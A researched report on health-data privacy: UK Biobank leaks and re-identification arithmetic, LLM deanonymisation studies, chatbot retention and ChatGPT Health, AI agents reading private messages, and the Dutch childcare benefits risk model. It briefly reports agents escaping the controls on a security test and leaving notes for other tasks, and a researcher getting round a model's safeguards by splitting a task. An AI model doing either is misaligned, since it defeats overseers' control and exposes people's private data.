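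Some of the copies reached the open internet. Scientific journals increasingly ask researchers to publish the code behind their results, and most researchers use GitHub, a website for sharing code. Some uploaded volunteers' data along with their code. UK Biobank first found such a file in 2022. On 14 March 2026 the Guardian reported that one file held millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 volunteers. In *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, Rocher and Morley count at least 80 legal takedown notices. medConfidential counts over 500 incidents and says that UK Biobank admits this only in private. Both figures could be right if researchers removed many files without a formal notice.

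UK Biobank responded with compulsory training, a tool that researchers must use to check code before publishing it, and daily automated searches. It also suspended a major US university, which medConfidential identifies as Yale. Deleting a file from GitHub does not delete the copies that other people made while it was public, so these leaks are harder to contain than the Xianyu listings.

### Finding a person in records without names

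The files on GitHub contained no names, but the Guardian identified a volunteer who had agreed to help. A reporter found her hospital diagnoses using her month and year of birth and details of a major operation, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026).

A few facts can be enough to identify a volunteer. Suppose an invented volunteer, Margaret, was born in June 1951 and had a heart valve replaced in March 2014. Someone who knows this and has a leaked file containing each volunteer's sex, month of birth and dated hospital records could find her entry.

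| What the searcher knows | Volunteers who fit |
|---|---|
| She is in UK Biobank | 500,000 |
| She was born in June 1951 | 1,250 |
| She is a woman | 625 |
| She had an operation that 1 in 100 people have had | About 6 |
| She had it in March 2014 | Usually 1 |

Volunteers were between 40 and 69 when they joined, so they were born in about 400 different months, an average of 1,250 people per month. If the operations were spread evenly over 20 years, or 240 months, the chance that another of the women had hers in the same month as Margaret would be between 2% and 3%. A searcher who finds the right row can also read the rest of it, including diagnoses that Margaret has never mentioned to anyone.

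Real data is less evenly spread, because UK Biobank has more volunteers born in some years than in others, and surgeons perform some operations far more often at certain ages. But the result does not depend on the operation being rare. If one woman in ten had had it, about 62 would remain before the last step, and Margaret would still be the only one who had it in her month about three times in four. The odds are similar if the operation is rare and the searcher knows only the year. A wrong date protects her more, because the search then finds nobody or the wrong person.

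The most important assumption, in the first row of the table, is that the searcher knows Margaret took part. Without that knowledge, a match is much weaker evidence. UK Biobank includes roughly one in 45 British people of her generation, so on average about one other woman in the country shares all the facts in the table. The search would usually find nothing, and a single match would be Margaret slightly less than half the time. A sample offers this protection, but Foresight's data did not because it covered nearly everyone in England. The Guardian's volunteer also lacked this protection because the reporters knew she had taken part.

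Adding a second hospital admission, with its month, would make a false match very unlikely. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, even an incomplete one. That figure comes from a statistical model rather than actual searches, and few strangers know 15 such facts about someone, though a former husband or an employer might know many of them.

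Besides removing names, UK Biobank withholds exact dates of birth, the hospital where a patient stayed, rare occupations and doctors' free-text notes, and it blurs faces in brain scans. It gives locations only on request, usually to the nearest kilometre. These measures stop some searches, but the data still includes the month of birth and the dates of treatment, which medical researchers need and which the Guardian's reporters used.

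### What language models add

The searcher still has to learn when Margaret was born and when she had her operation. Her family knows this, and a stranger might find it out from years of posts she made under a username on a patients' forum. Reading the posts and working out who wrote them used to take a lot of patience, but language models can now do much of this work.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, had models infer eight traits, including age, sex, income and place of residence, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. For most users the researchers had no confirmed answers, so they compared the models' guesses with labels from human readers, who could also look things up online. By this measure, GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The researchers estimated that it worked 240 times faster than people and at a hundredth of the cost. The experiment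 measured how well a model does a careful reader's job, but not whether the readers were right.

Inferring a trait about someone is easier than finding their name. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their real identities. They removed the identifying details and gave the rest to an AI agent with web access. The agent correctly named about two thirds of the users, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right.

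They also tested matching accounts between two sets. One model picked out revealing details from the posts, a search program shortlisted accounts with similar details, and a model then compared the candidates and could reject them all. At best, this method matched 68% of the accounts, with nine in ten of its matches correct. Older methods matched almost none. The method may work less well on people who want to stay anonymous, because they are probably more careful about what they write than people who link their forum account to their real name.

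Names can also be recovered from research data. Anthropic had published interviews with professionals about their use of AI after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took 24 interviews in which scientists described particular projects and used a language model with web search to link six of them to published work. Li got around the model's safeguards by splitting the task into steps that looked harmless. Scientists are easier to identify than most patients because they publish their work.

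None of these experiments used hospital records. They cover the first half of an attack on UK Biobank, gathering facts about a person from that person's writing. The second half is a search through a table, which a spreadsheet can do. The Oversight Committee treats the combination as a real risk and wants a statistical analysis that takes account of the latest AI models, rare diseases and volunteers' habits on social media.

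The committee also worries that someone might prompt models trained on the data to reproduce volunteers' records, as has happened with the training text of language models. Delphi-2M, a forecasting model similar to Foresight, was trained on the records of about 400,000 UK Biobank volunteers. Researchers who train such a model on the platform will want to export it as a research output. Its weights would be as hard to inspect as Foresight's, so an output check that covers models would need to test them with extraction attacks. UK Biobank has not yet published a method for this.

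### UK Biobank's defence and its critics

In an earlier letter to volunteers, sent in March and also called *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (2026), Collins denied that there had been any hack or data breach. He wrote that after 14 years UK Biobank had no evidence that anyone had identified a volunteer against their will. In his view, the identification of the woman in the Guardian's story was not a failure of the charity's safeguards, because she had supplied the details herself and planned to stay in the study.

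He is right that the exercise needed her help, and the arithmetic above supports him on one point, because the reporters knew that she was a participant. But relatives, friends and colleagues often know the kind of facts she supplied. Her cooperation made the test ethical, but someone could have used the same method without permission.

The committee described the record as fewer than one identification in 500,000 over 14 years, counting only the cases that UK Biobank has heard of. Anyone who looked up a neighbour's diagnoses in a leaked file would have no reason to report it, so the figure is little evidence of how often people are identified or how easy it is to identify them. The committee acknowledged a lack of hard evidence on the subject and recommended research.

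Its chair was less careful in the letter that accompanied the report. He told volunteers that researchers receive neither directly identifying information nor "indirectly identifiable information", such as a rare occupation. A month of birth combined with the date of an operation is indirectly identifying. Rocher and Morley point out that the ICO treats data as personal if someone could identify people in it using public resources and standard investigative techniques. UK Biobank says on its own website that the ICO calls the charity's research data pseudonymised, a category that UK law counts as personal data. On that reading, posting the records publicly was a personal data breach.

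medConfidential uses the criminal law to make the same point. The ICO is looking into whether a third party committed an offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers unlawfully obtaining personal data. If the files held no personal data, there would be nothing to investigate.

medConfidential criticises the review most harshly. The review committee interviewed seven executives and two volunteers, all in one day, and no other staff. Its secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, and all five members already sat on the charity's board or its committees, although the committee also hired the outside risk expert. medConfidential also complains that the terms of reference left out the GitHub leaks. This is only partly fair, because the committee discussed careless uploads and traced them to the downloads that researchers still hold. But it never gave the number of leaks,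 which volunteers would surely want to know.

Many scientists were more favourable. Several of those quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* praised the decision to publish the findings in full. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist, warned that restricting access also delays or prevents discoveries, and that this harm is rarely visible. He sits on UK Biobank's access committee, and others who praised the report use the data. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, as researchers have published more than 18,000 papers using the data.

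UK Biobank contacted about 425,000 volunteers by email or post, and 158 had confirmed by 22 May that they were withdrawing. The committee found that people were most upset by hearing the news from the media first. UK Biobank began sending emails five days after the minister's announcement and sent the last letters on 7 May.

### Nine recommendations and a slow reopening

The board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations:

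1. Report serious incidents to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours.
2. Hold contact details for every volunteer and be able to write to them all on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the charity's security.
4. Review how researchers get access and how the charity supervises them, including the penalties for misuse.
5. Set up a security team to look for misuse and leaked data.
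6. Remove downloaded copies from researchers' computers and audit the deletions.
7. Prevent downloads of individual records, at first with manual checks and later with automated ones.
8. Commission research into re-identification with other holders of health data.
9. Reconsider how much risk of exposure the board is prepared to accept.

Output checking is the measure that would have made the Xianyu exports much harder. The committee's statement that such an incident "should no longer be possible" once checks are in place is optimistic, because someone determined to steal data can disguise it, for instance by hiding values in an image or spreading them over many small tables. The automated system will use AI to sort files, and UK Biobank has yet to show how often it would miss a file that should be blocked. Checks also can't stop someone with a borrowed login from reading records on the screen.

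Luc Rocher, a co-author of the BMJ editorial, prefers systems such as OpenSAFELY, which English researchers use to study GP records. Researchers submit code that runs on the data and receive only the results, so they have no patient records to copy. This would suit many statistical studies. But Louise Thomas, who develops methods for analysing medical scans, told the Science Media Centre that researchers in her field have to work directly with the images, sometimes for months, and that this work would stop without exemptions from the platform. UK Biobank will have to decide how many exemptions it can grant without going back to relying on contracts.

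UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April and at first told researchers to expect it back in early May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, later announced a phased reopening from September and extended every project by six months. Researchers will not be able to download any results at first. UK Biobank will then introduce manual checks with limited capacity, followed by the automated system, which it hopes to have by early 2027, though the committee's timetable puts its completion between April and June. Institutions must also confirm that they have deleted the data from finished projects before their researchers can return.

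The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had found the platform met its requirements, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). In mid-November UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and from the bodies that supply the health records. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a briefing on 16 December about the staged reopening and what they will be allowed to export from the platform.

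## Chatbot conversations and agents that read private messages

People who ask a chatbot about an illness reveal in passing the kind of medical details that UK Biobank's volunteers shared with researchers only after signing a consent form. They often add things that hospitals don't record, such as what they have kept from their family. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

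### One conversation about epilepsy

Suppose Anna Weber, the invented epilepsy patient, lives in Ohio and has a free ChatGPT account. She writes that she had a seizure on Tuesday and hasn't told her employer, and she asks whether she can drive. OpenAI saves the chat to her account, and how long it stays there depends on what she does next. The retention periods below come mainly from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

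| What OpenAI holds | How long it normally keeps it |
|---|---|
| A saved or archived chat | Until Anna deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| A temporary chat, which stays out of her history | Up to 30 days |
| A file saved separately from the chat | Until she deletes the file, even if she has deleted the chat |
| Medical records from a connected hospital account | Up to 30 days after she disconnects the account |
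| Details from those records that appear in a chat | Until she deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |

OpenAI can keep deleted chats for longer for security or legal reasons. It also keeps chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. Taking Anna's name off her message would still leave the seizure, the day and anything she wrote about her job.

OpenAI lets some of its staff and contractors read chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, help users and fix faults, deal with legal matters, and improve its models. Users can opt out only of model improvement. The company logs this access and restricts it to people who need it, but asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review or use.

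Anna's chat can become training data too. OpenAI may use prompts, replies and uploaded files from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off. It doesn't use data from business, education and healthcare accounts this way by default. The same facts would therefore have more protection if Anna's doctor typed them into a hospital's ChatGPT account than if Anna typed them into her personal account.

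Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini also store chats and train on them unless users change their settings, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026). *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to train on children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely.

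A study of policies can establish only what companies allow themselves to do. King told ABC News that outsiders don't know what companies remove from chats before training. Policies also change. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would begin training on consumer chats unless users refused, and that if users allowed training, it would keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days.

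A model is unlikely to reproduce Anna's message word for word, because models seldom memorise text they have seen only once. The more realistic dangers for one person's chat are that an employee reads it or that it leaks from storage.

Memory features differ from memorisation because the service keeps information from earlier chats outside the model and adds it to later chats. KC and colleagues point out that users can look up and remove what a memory feature has saved, but not what a model has memorised. A saved note about Anna's epilepsy would be useful when she asks ChatGPT about a new drug. It could also influence the answer when she asks for help with a job application, unless she deletes the note or starts a temporary chat with personalisation turned off.

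### Court orders, search engines and open storage

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission. Its lawyers wanted evidence from users' chats of how often ChatGPT reproduced those articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to erase (Gross, 2026, *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*). OpenAI told users that the order did not affect whether it trained on their chats. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already set aside.

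In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI wanted to search them and hand over only the relevant ones, since nearly all were unrelated to the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. He relied on the removal of identifying details and on a court order limiting who could see the conversations, and he noted that users had given them to OpenAI voluntarily.

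These safeguards make it unlikely that a stranger will read a particular person's chat. But the people who wrote the chats had no say, and Wang had earlier refused a user's request to take part in the case. De-identification also works less well on conversations than on tables, because an identifying detail can appear anywhere in the text.

Other people made their chats public without meaning to. ChatGPT users can create a link to a chat and send it to a friend. In July 2025 the magazine Fast Company found thousands of these chats in Google's search results. The users had ticked a box that made the chat discoverable, but OpenAI concluded that the option made accidental sharing too easy. It removed the option and worked with search engines to take the pages down. The following month Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok's share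 button had published them without warning users that search engines could find them.

A third kind of exposure comes from companies that give users access to other developers' models, such as 302.ai, which offers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others. In October 2026 researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, reported that 302.ai had left 17.6 million files in cloud storage that anyone could open. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Some contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses.

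Some of the logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer support chatbot. Its customers probably did not know that 302.ai held their conversations. The files went offline after Cybernews contacted the company, and the researchers found no evidence that criminals had copied them. The developers of the underlying models had not suffered a breach, so their security did not protect these customers.

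The flaw is common among small AI services. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that the app Chat & Ask AI exposed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The app's maker fixed the flaw within hours of hearing about it in January 2026, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. The researcher who found it then tested 200 iPhone and iPad apps and found the same flaw in 103.

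Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos tested widely used AI services for leaks by sending them about two million prompts, each containing unique web addresses and login credentials. Outsiders visited the addresses and used the logins, according to the newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos found signs that attackers had compromised some providers and that companies running models for others had looked at customers' prompts without authorisation.

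### Medical records in ChatGPT

On 23 July 2026 OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to adults in the United States. Users can connect it to Apple Health, the clinic chain One Medical, the testing company Function Health and records from US hospital systems. ChatGPT can then compare a new blood test with earlier ones, or take a food allergy into account when it suggests a restaurant.

OpenAI had been testing a separate health space with a limited group since January. More than 70% of the group's health conversations took place outside it, so the company let ChatGPT use connected records in any chat. The separate space was less convenient, but it kept health information apart from chats about other subjects. The rules have changed several times since.

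| 2026 | Use of records in chats | Use for training |
|---|---|---|
| January | Only in the separate health space | None of the space's chats, files or memories |
| July | In any chat, but ChatGPT asks permission first by default | Neither connected records nor chats that use them, whatever the user's settings |
| September | New connections allow "low-risk actions" by default | No change |
| November | No change | Chats that refer to connected records, depending on the user's settings, but not the records themselves |

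The September default appears to let ChatGPT read records without asking each time, because the menu in OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* lists it as a broader permission than "Allow read actions". Users can still choose to approve every request.

OpenAI made the November change when it updated its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) on the 19th. It says training on these chats will make ChatGPT a better health assistant. OpenAI distinguishes between a record and a conversation about the record, but this offers little protection. If Anna asks what her latest blood test means, ChatGPT's answer will probably repeat the result. OpenAI can't train on the hospital's copy of that result, but it may train on the answer. The change doesn't affect people who had already turned off model improvement, but in July nobody needed to turn it off to keep these chats out of training.

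OpenAI does not specify in the notice whether the change covers chats from July to November, which it had promised users it would not train on. It says only that it "may" give additional notice of material changes. The Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that a company that quietly changes its terms to use existing data for AI could be acting unfairly or deceptively. That warning would seem to apply if OpenAI used the earlier chats without telling people.

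HIPAA doesn't protect the copy of Anna's records that she sends to ChatGPT, just as it doesn't protect her seizure diary. OpenAI offers hospitals and doctors separate products that support HIPAA compliance. EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) quotes Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the privacy group, who warned in January that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and could change them at any time. The November notice confirmed that it could change them.

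She understated the law somewhat, because consumer protection rules still apply to a company that breaks its promises. OpenAI also acknowledges in the notice that health data laws in Washington and Nevada may cover some of the information. These laws mainly protect people in those states, so Anna, in Ohio, probably couldn't rely on them.

### People who write to someone with an agent

Anna can read OpenAI's terms before she connects her records, but someone whose messages reach an AI company through a friend's account doesn't get that chance. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, such as sorting email or arranging a trip, and it needs access to the user's accounts. Suppose Anna's brother Tom, who lives in Dublin, connects an agent to his email, and Anna writes to him about her seizure. The company that runs the agent can now process her health information without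 her agreement.

On 4 December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which had negotiated with Meta, published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). Several companies had planned to train models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages, but they agreed not to after talks with the DPC. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion on both users and non-users, and a breach of the GDPR.

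The DPC did not name the companies, so users can't tell whether their service is among them. It has commitments from several companies on health and other special category data and is still negotiating. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* describes the agreement as covering Europe, which would leave Americans' messages outside it. The agreement covers only training, so Tom's agent can still read Anna's email.

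The difference between reading and training matters in law. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so Tom is probably free to use an agent on his own inbox. The company can argue that it reads the email only on his instructions, much as an email provider scans messages for spam. It can't make that argument about training, which serves its own purposes. Tom can't give explicit consent on Anna's behalf, and mentioning her diagnosis in a private email doesn't make it public. The company would therefore struggle to find a legal basis for training on her health data.

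Ordinary messages are harder to judge, because a company could claim a legitimate interest in using them. The Cologne court accepted Meta's training on public posts even where they mentioned other people, partly because it thought the interference was slight. People who write private messages have much stronger reasons to expect that only the recipient will read them, which supports the DPC's position.

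An agent can also do more with a message than a spam filter does. It might record Anna's seizure in Tom's memory settings or mention it when arranging a family holiday. KC and colleagues describe an extreme case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the controls on an internal security test. Some left notes in outside storage that nobody had designed for passing information between tasks. Agents working on different tasks found the notes, along with exposed login details.

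Anna has the right under the GDPR to learn what data a company holds about her, to object to its use and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. To use these rights, she would have to know that Tom has an agent and which company runs it. The DPC reminds people that they can opt out of AI training, but only Tom can use the opt-out in his account. A company could protect her better by not keeping other people's messages after the agent finishes a task.

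### An insurance application

Training on private messages is at least a single act that a regulator can prohibit. KC and colleagues are concerned with harm that arises although nobody appears to have broken a rule, which they call compositional privacy harm. They define it by three conditions:

- Every step is lawful when considered alone.
- Every step is necessary, so removing or changing one would have prevented the harm.
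- The chain as a whole takes information out of the setting in which someone shared it, against that setting's norms or a law protecting the information, and this has a real effect on the person.

Their example concerns X, a cancer survivor in a country where the law lets people withhold a past diagnosis from insurers. France and several other European countries have such laws.

| What happens | Why it seems lawful | What would have prevented the harm |
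|---|---|---|
| X tells a chatbot about a fear that the cancer will return | X chose to share this and had turned the memory feature on | No memory feature |
| X asks the chatbot for help with an insurance form, and it drafts answers that mention regular hospital check-ups and a "health-related" career break | The provider's stated purpose is personalised assistance | Limiting each memory to the kind of conversation it came from |
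| The insurer's software rates X as a higher risk | It assesses only the answers that X submitted | Software that ignores indirect signs of a protected diagnosis |

X pays more because of an illness that the law allowed X to keep private, even though the draft never mentions cancer and the chatbot's provider shares nothing with the insurer.

The requirement that every step be lawful is the hardest to meet. KC and colleagues concede that using the memories in an insurance form might breach purpose limitation, but argue that "personalised assistance" covers it. That is doubtful, because health data usually needs explicit consent for a specified purpose, and a regulator could decide that a purpose broad enough to include both emotional support and insurance forms is not specific. The insurer might also be breaking the law if the protection for cancer survivors extends to indirect signs of the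 disease.

KC and colleagues reply that, even then, anyone who looked at a single step would miss the problem. The provider would check whether its memory store was secure, and the insurer would check whether its software was accurate and unbiased. This is a good reason to examine the whole chain, but it is about detecting the problem. If one of the steps turns out to be unlawful, the example no longer fits their definition, even though X is no better off.

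Whether every step was necessary depends on what X would have done without the chatbot. X might have mentioned the hospital check-ups anyway. X also had the chance to read the draft before submitting it, and leaving out one phrase might have kept the premium down. But few applicants could guess how an insurer's software interprets a career break.

The harm to X clearly meets the remaining condition, because the higher premium defeats the purpose of the law that protects cancer survivors. The case would be weaker in a country without such a law, where an insurer could ask about the cancer directly and an honest answer would reveal more than the chatbot's draft did.

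KC and colleagues also outline a simpler version in which the insurer's system can draw on the chatbot's memory or model. This version is a weaker example of lawful steps causing harm, because giving an insurer access to private conversations about cancer would need its own legal basis.

### Who could be held responsible

X could contest the insurer's decision if software alone made it, or ask for an explanation, but in either case the insurer can reply that it used X's own answers. The insurer and the chatbot's provider are not joint controllers, because they have no shared purpose, so neither is automatically responsible for what the other did.

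KC and colleagues want each party's responsibility to depend on its part in moving the information from one setting to another. The chatbot's provider would then bear the most responsibility, because it designed the memory feature and it alone could know that the reference to check-ups came from a conversation about fear of cancer. KC and colleagues propose that such systems record the setting in which a person shared something and check whether a later use suits that setting, instead of retrieving whatever seems relevant. The GDPR already requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, which gives a regulator grounds to ask for this.

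OpenAI offers a partial version by letting ChatGPT users keep memories from one project out of their other chats. Users have to set this up themselves, before they know which memory will cause problems. OpenAI also has safeguards that check whether sharing health information through another connected service matches what the user asked for. These would probably not have helped X, who asked for and received help with an insurance form.

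The insurer is better placed to prevent this harm when the applicant has used a chatbot run by someone else. It could test, without seeing any conversations, whether its software penalises people for indirect signs of a diagnosis they may lawfully withhold. This would also protect applicants who mention their check-ups without a chatbot's help.

The insurance case is invented, and KC and colleagues do not determine which combinations of steps cause the most serious harm in real services. This would be difficult to find out, because someone in X's position would see the higher premium but not the steps that led to it.

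## The Dutch childcare benefits risk model

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a model to choose which claims its staff should check. Data protection law calls this profiling, the automated use of personal data to score people or predict something about them. Parents whose payments stopped could not see the score that had singled them out. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The model caused only part of the harm, because strict rules and officials' own decisions turned small mistakes into ruinous debts.

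### How the model scored a claim

The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published the fullest account of the model in July 2020, in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. About 583,000 households received the benefit. The tax authority paid it in advance, often before checking anything, and calculated the final amount after the year ended.

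The authority trained the model on past claims that were known to be correct or incorrect. The model compared each new claim with these examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the number of children and the distance between the family's home and the childcare. Each indicator was worth a number of points, and the total gave a risk score between 0 and 1. The authority regularly retrained the model on new examples, which added some indicators and removed others, and for this reason called it self-learning.

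Every month staff received the 100 claims with the highest scores to check by hand. The authority said that in principle staff also checked every claim scoring above 0.8. The authority could hold back payment while the parent sent in documents. Staff could not see which indicators had produced a score.

The model screened for incorrect claims, which are far more common than fraudulent ones. The head of the benefits department told the regulator that the aim was to catch mistakes before parents had received money they would have to pay back.

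The authority had a lawful reason to know people's nationality, since foreign parents qualify only if they live in the Netherlands legally. But it also used whether a claimant was Dutch as an input to the model, and not being Dutch raised the risk score. This was never enough by itself to produce a high score. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted people with dual nationality as Dutch.

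The finance minister said the authority had added the indicator because of the results of earlier checks. This reasoning can be circular. If inspectors examine foreigners' claims more closely, they will find more mistakes in them, and a model trained on the results will treat foreigners as a higher risk.

Records confirm that the model used the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, although the authority said the model had used it since 2013. The authority dropped the indicator after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict incorrect claims, not because of concerns about discrimination.

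### What the law and officials did

A check should have meant only some paperwork for an honest family. The consequences were far worse because a missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's share of the cost, was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes these recoveries in detail.

Suppose a mother on a low income uses childcare costing €20,000 a year. The state pays 96% of this, or €19,200, and she pays €800. If she pays her share late, she could have to repay the whole €19,200. A wealthy family with the same bill would receive 33.3% and have to repay €6,660 for the same mistake.

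Officials could label a parent a fraudster for any error, however small. If that parent also had to repay more than €3,000, the authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let them pay in instalments. The authority's fraud teams had to recover enough money to cover their own costs, which gave them a reason to pursue weak cases. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their homes or jobs, and the strain ended marriages.

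A gentler recovery policy would have prevented most of this even with the same model. The model also seems to have selected too few claims to explain the scale of the scandal. At 100 a month, it would have selected about 7,200 between 2013 and the end of 2018, whereas 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021. It may have selected more if many claims scored above 0.8, but other routes to an investigation clearly mattered. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how large a role the model played. Its later *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives an algorithm "a leading role", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

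One of the other routes was the CAF, a team that investigated organised fraud, often by looking at childcare providers and then their customers. Staff searched the authority's databases by nationality. In 2014, they searched for everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had claimed a benefit since the start of 2013, and found 6,074 people who had claimed childcare benefit. Unlike the model, these searches also identified Dutch citizens with a second nationality.

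Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published figures comparing the odds of selection for people of foreign descent with those for everyone else.

| How the authority singled people out | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| CAF investigations | 16.10 | Not available |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| FSV, a list of suspected fraudsters | 5.25 | 3.90 |

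An odds ratio of 1 would mean equal odds. The largest gap came from a team of officials, and the label that barred people from paying in instalments was almost as unequal as the model. The ratios do not show what caused the gaps, since families of foreign descent may also differ in income or in how much benefit they claim. But they do show that the authority would have treated people unequally even without a model.

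### The regulator's findings and fines

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, found three violations and fined the finance minister, as data controller, €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The minister accepted all three findings.

| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| Keeping Dutch citizens' second nationality on file, although it did not affect their benefit | €750,000 |
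| Using nationality as an indicator in the risk model | €1 million |
| Using nationality in searches for organised fraud | €1 million |

The regulator set higher fines for the model and the searches because it also found both discriminatory. It thought the authority could have used a more precise indicator of entitlement, such as Dutch nationality, EU nationality with registration in a Dutch municipality, or another nationality with a valid residence permit. This indicator still depends partly on nationality, but the authority would have been checking whether someone qualified instead of treating every foreigner as a risk.

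The regulator also counted the tax authority's false statements against it. In July 2017 the head of the authority told the regulator that the authority held no data on claimants' second nationality and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The authority did not correct this until April 2019.

In April 2022 the regulator imposed another fine, of €3.7 million, for the FSV, according to the law firm Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023). The list contained signals of suspected fraud about at least 244,273 people. Some of the signals were wrong, and the authority had no legal basis for keeping the list.

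Amnesty goes further than the regulator and calls the use of nationality in the model racial profiling. It argues that the indicator treated people as more likely to cheat because of their group, and that nationality stood in for ethnicity. The link between nationality and ethnicity is looser than Amnesty suggests, because the model treated a Dutch citizen born in Morocco the same as one born in Utrecht unless other indicators set them apart. The CAF's searches fit the description of racial profiling better. Amnesty presents the model as a small but underreported part of the scandal.

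### Compensation in 2026

The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000, and more to those who had lost more. By the end of 2025 it had finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases, according to its progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026). Parents with larger losses are still waiting, and the government wants to make all of them an offer by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that the main foundation handling these claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675. At that pace, it would finish fewer than half of the roughly 10,000 claims that the target implies for the remaining 15 months.

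On 25 November 2026 the District Court of The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling in parliament on 3 December (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). If the ruling stands, other children may be able to claim compensation for growing up in debt.

### How errors fall on one group

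Fraud is rare, so even a fairly accurate model mostly flags honest people. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent, and its model flags half of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. That is 1,000 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones, so 83% of the 5,900 families the agency sends for checks have done nothing wrong.

The 5% is an average. Suppose group A submits 80,000 claims and group B submits 20,000, and both groups commit fraud at the same rate.

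| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 78,400 | 19,600 | 98,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 2,352 (3%) | 2,548 (13%) | 4,900 (5%) |

The totals are the same as before, so a manager who looks only at them would miss the difference between the groups. Group B makes a fifth of the claims but accounts for more than half of the wrongly flagged ones. An honest family in group B is over four times as likely to face a check as one in group A. The same arithmetic applies to false matches in face recognition and to software that scores people for deportation.

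### Why deleting nationality is not enough

Removing the group variable from the data does not fix the problem if the model still has proxies, which are variables that stand in for the removed one, as a postcode can for ethnicity.

In the example, suppose 60% of group B's honest families live in certain districts, compared with 5% of group A's. The agency deletes the column that records each family's group, but the model learns to flag 20% of honest claims from those districts and 2% from elsewhere. It then flags 12.8% of honest claims from group B (60% of 20%, plus 40% of 2%) and 2.9% of those from group A, so the gap is almost the same as before the column was deleted.

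Deleting the postcode as well might not help, because income, household size or the type of childcare could carry some of the same information. Removing every variable that correlates with ethnicity would leave little to predict with. The practical alternative is to test the results for each ethnic group, but that requires knowing each person's ethnicity.

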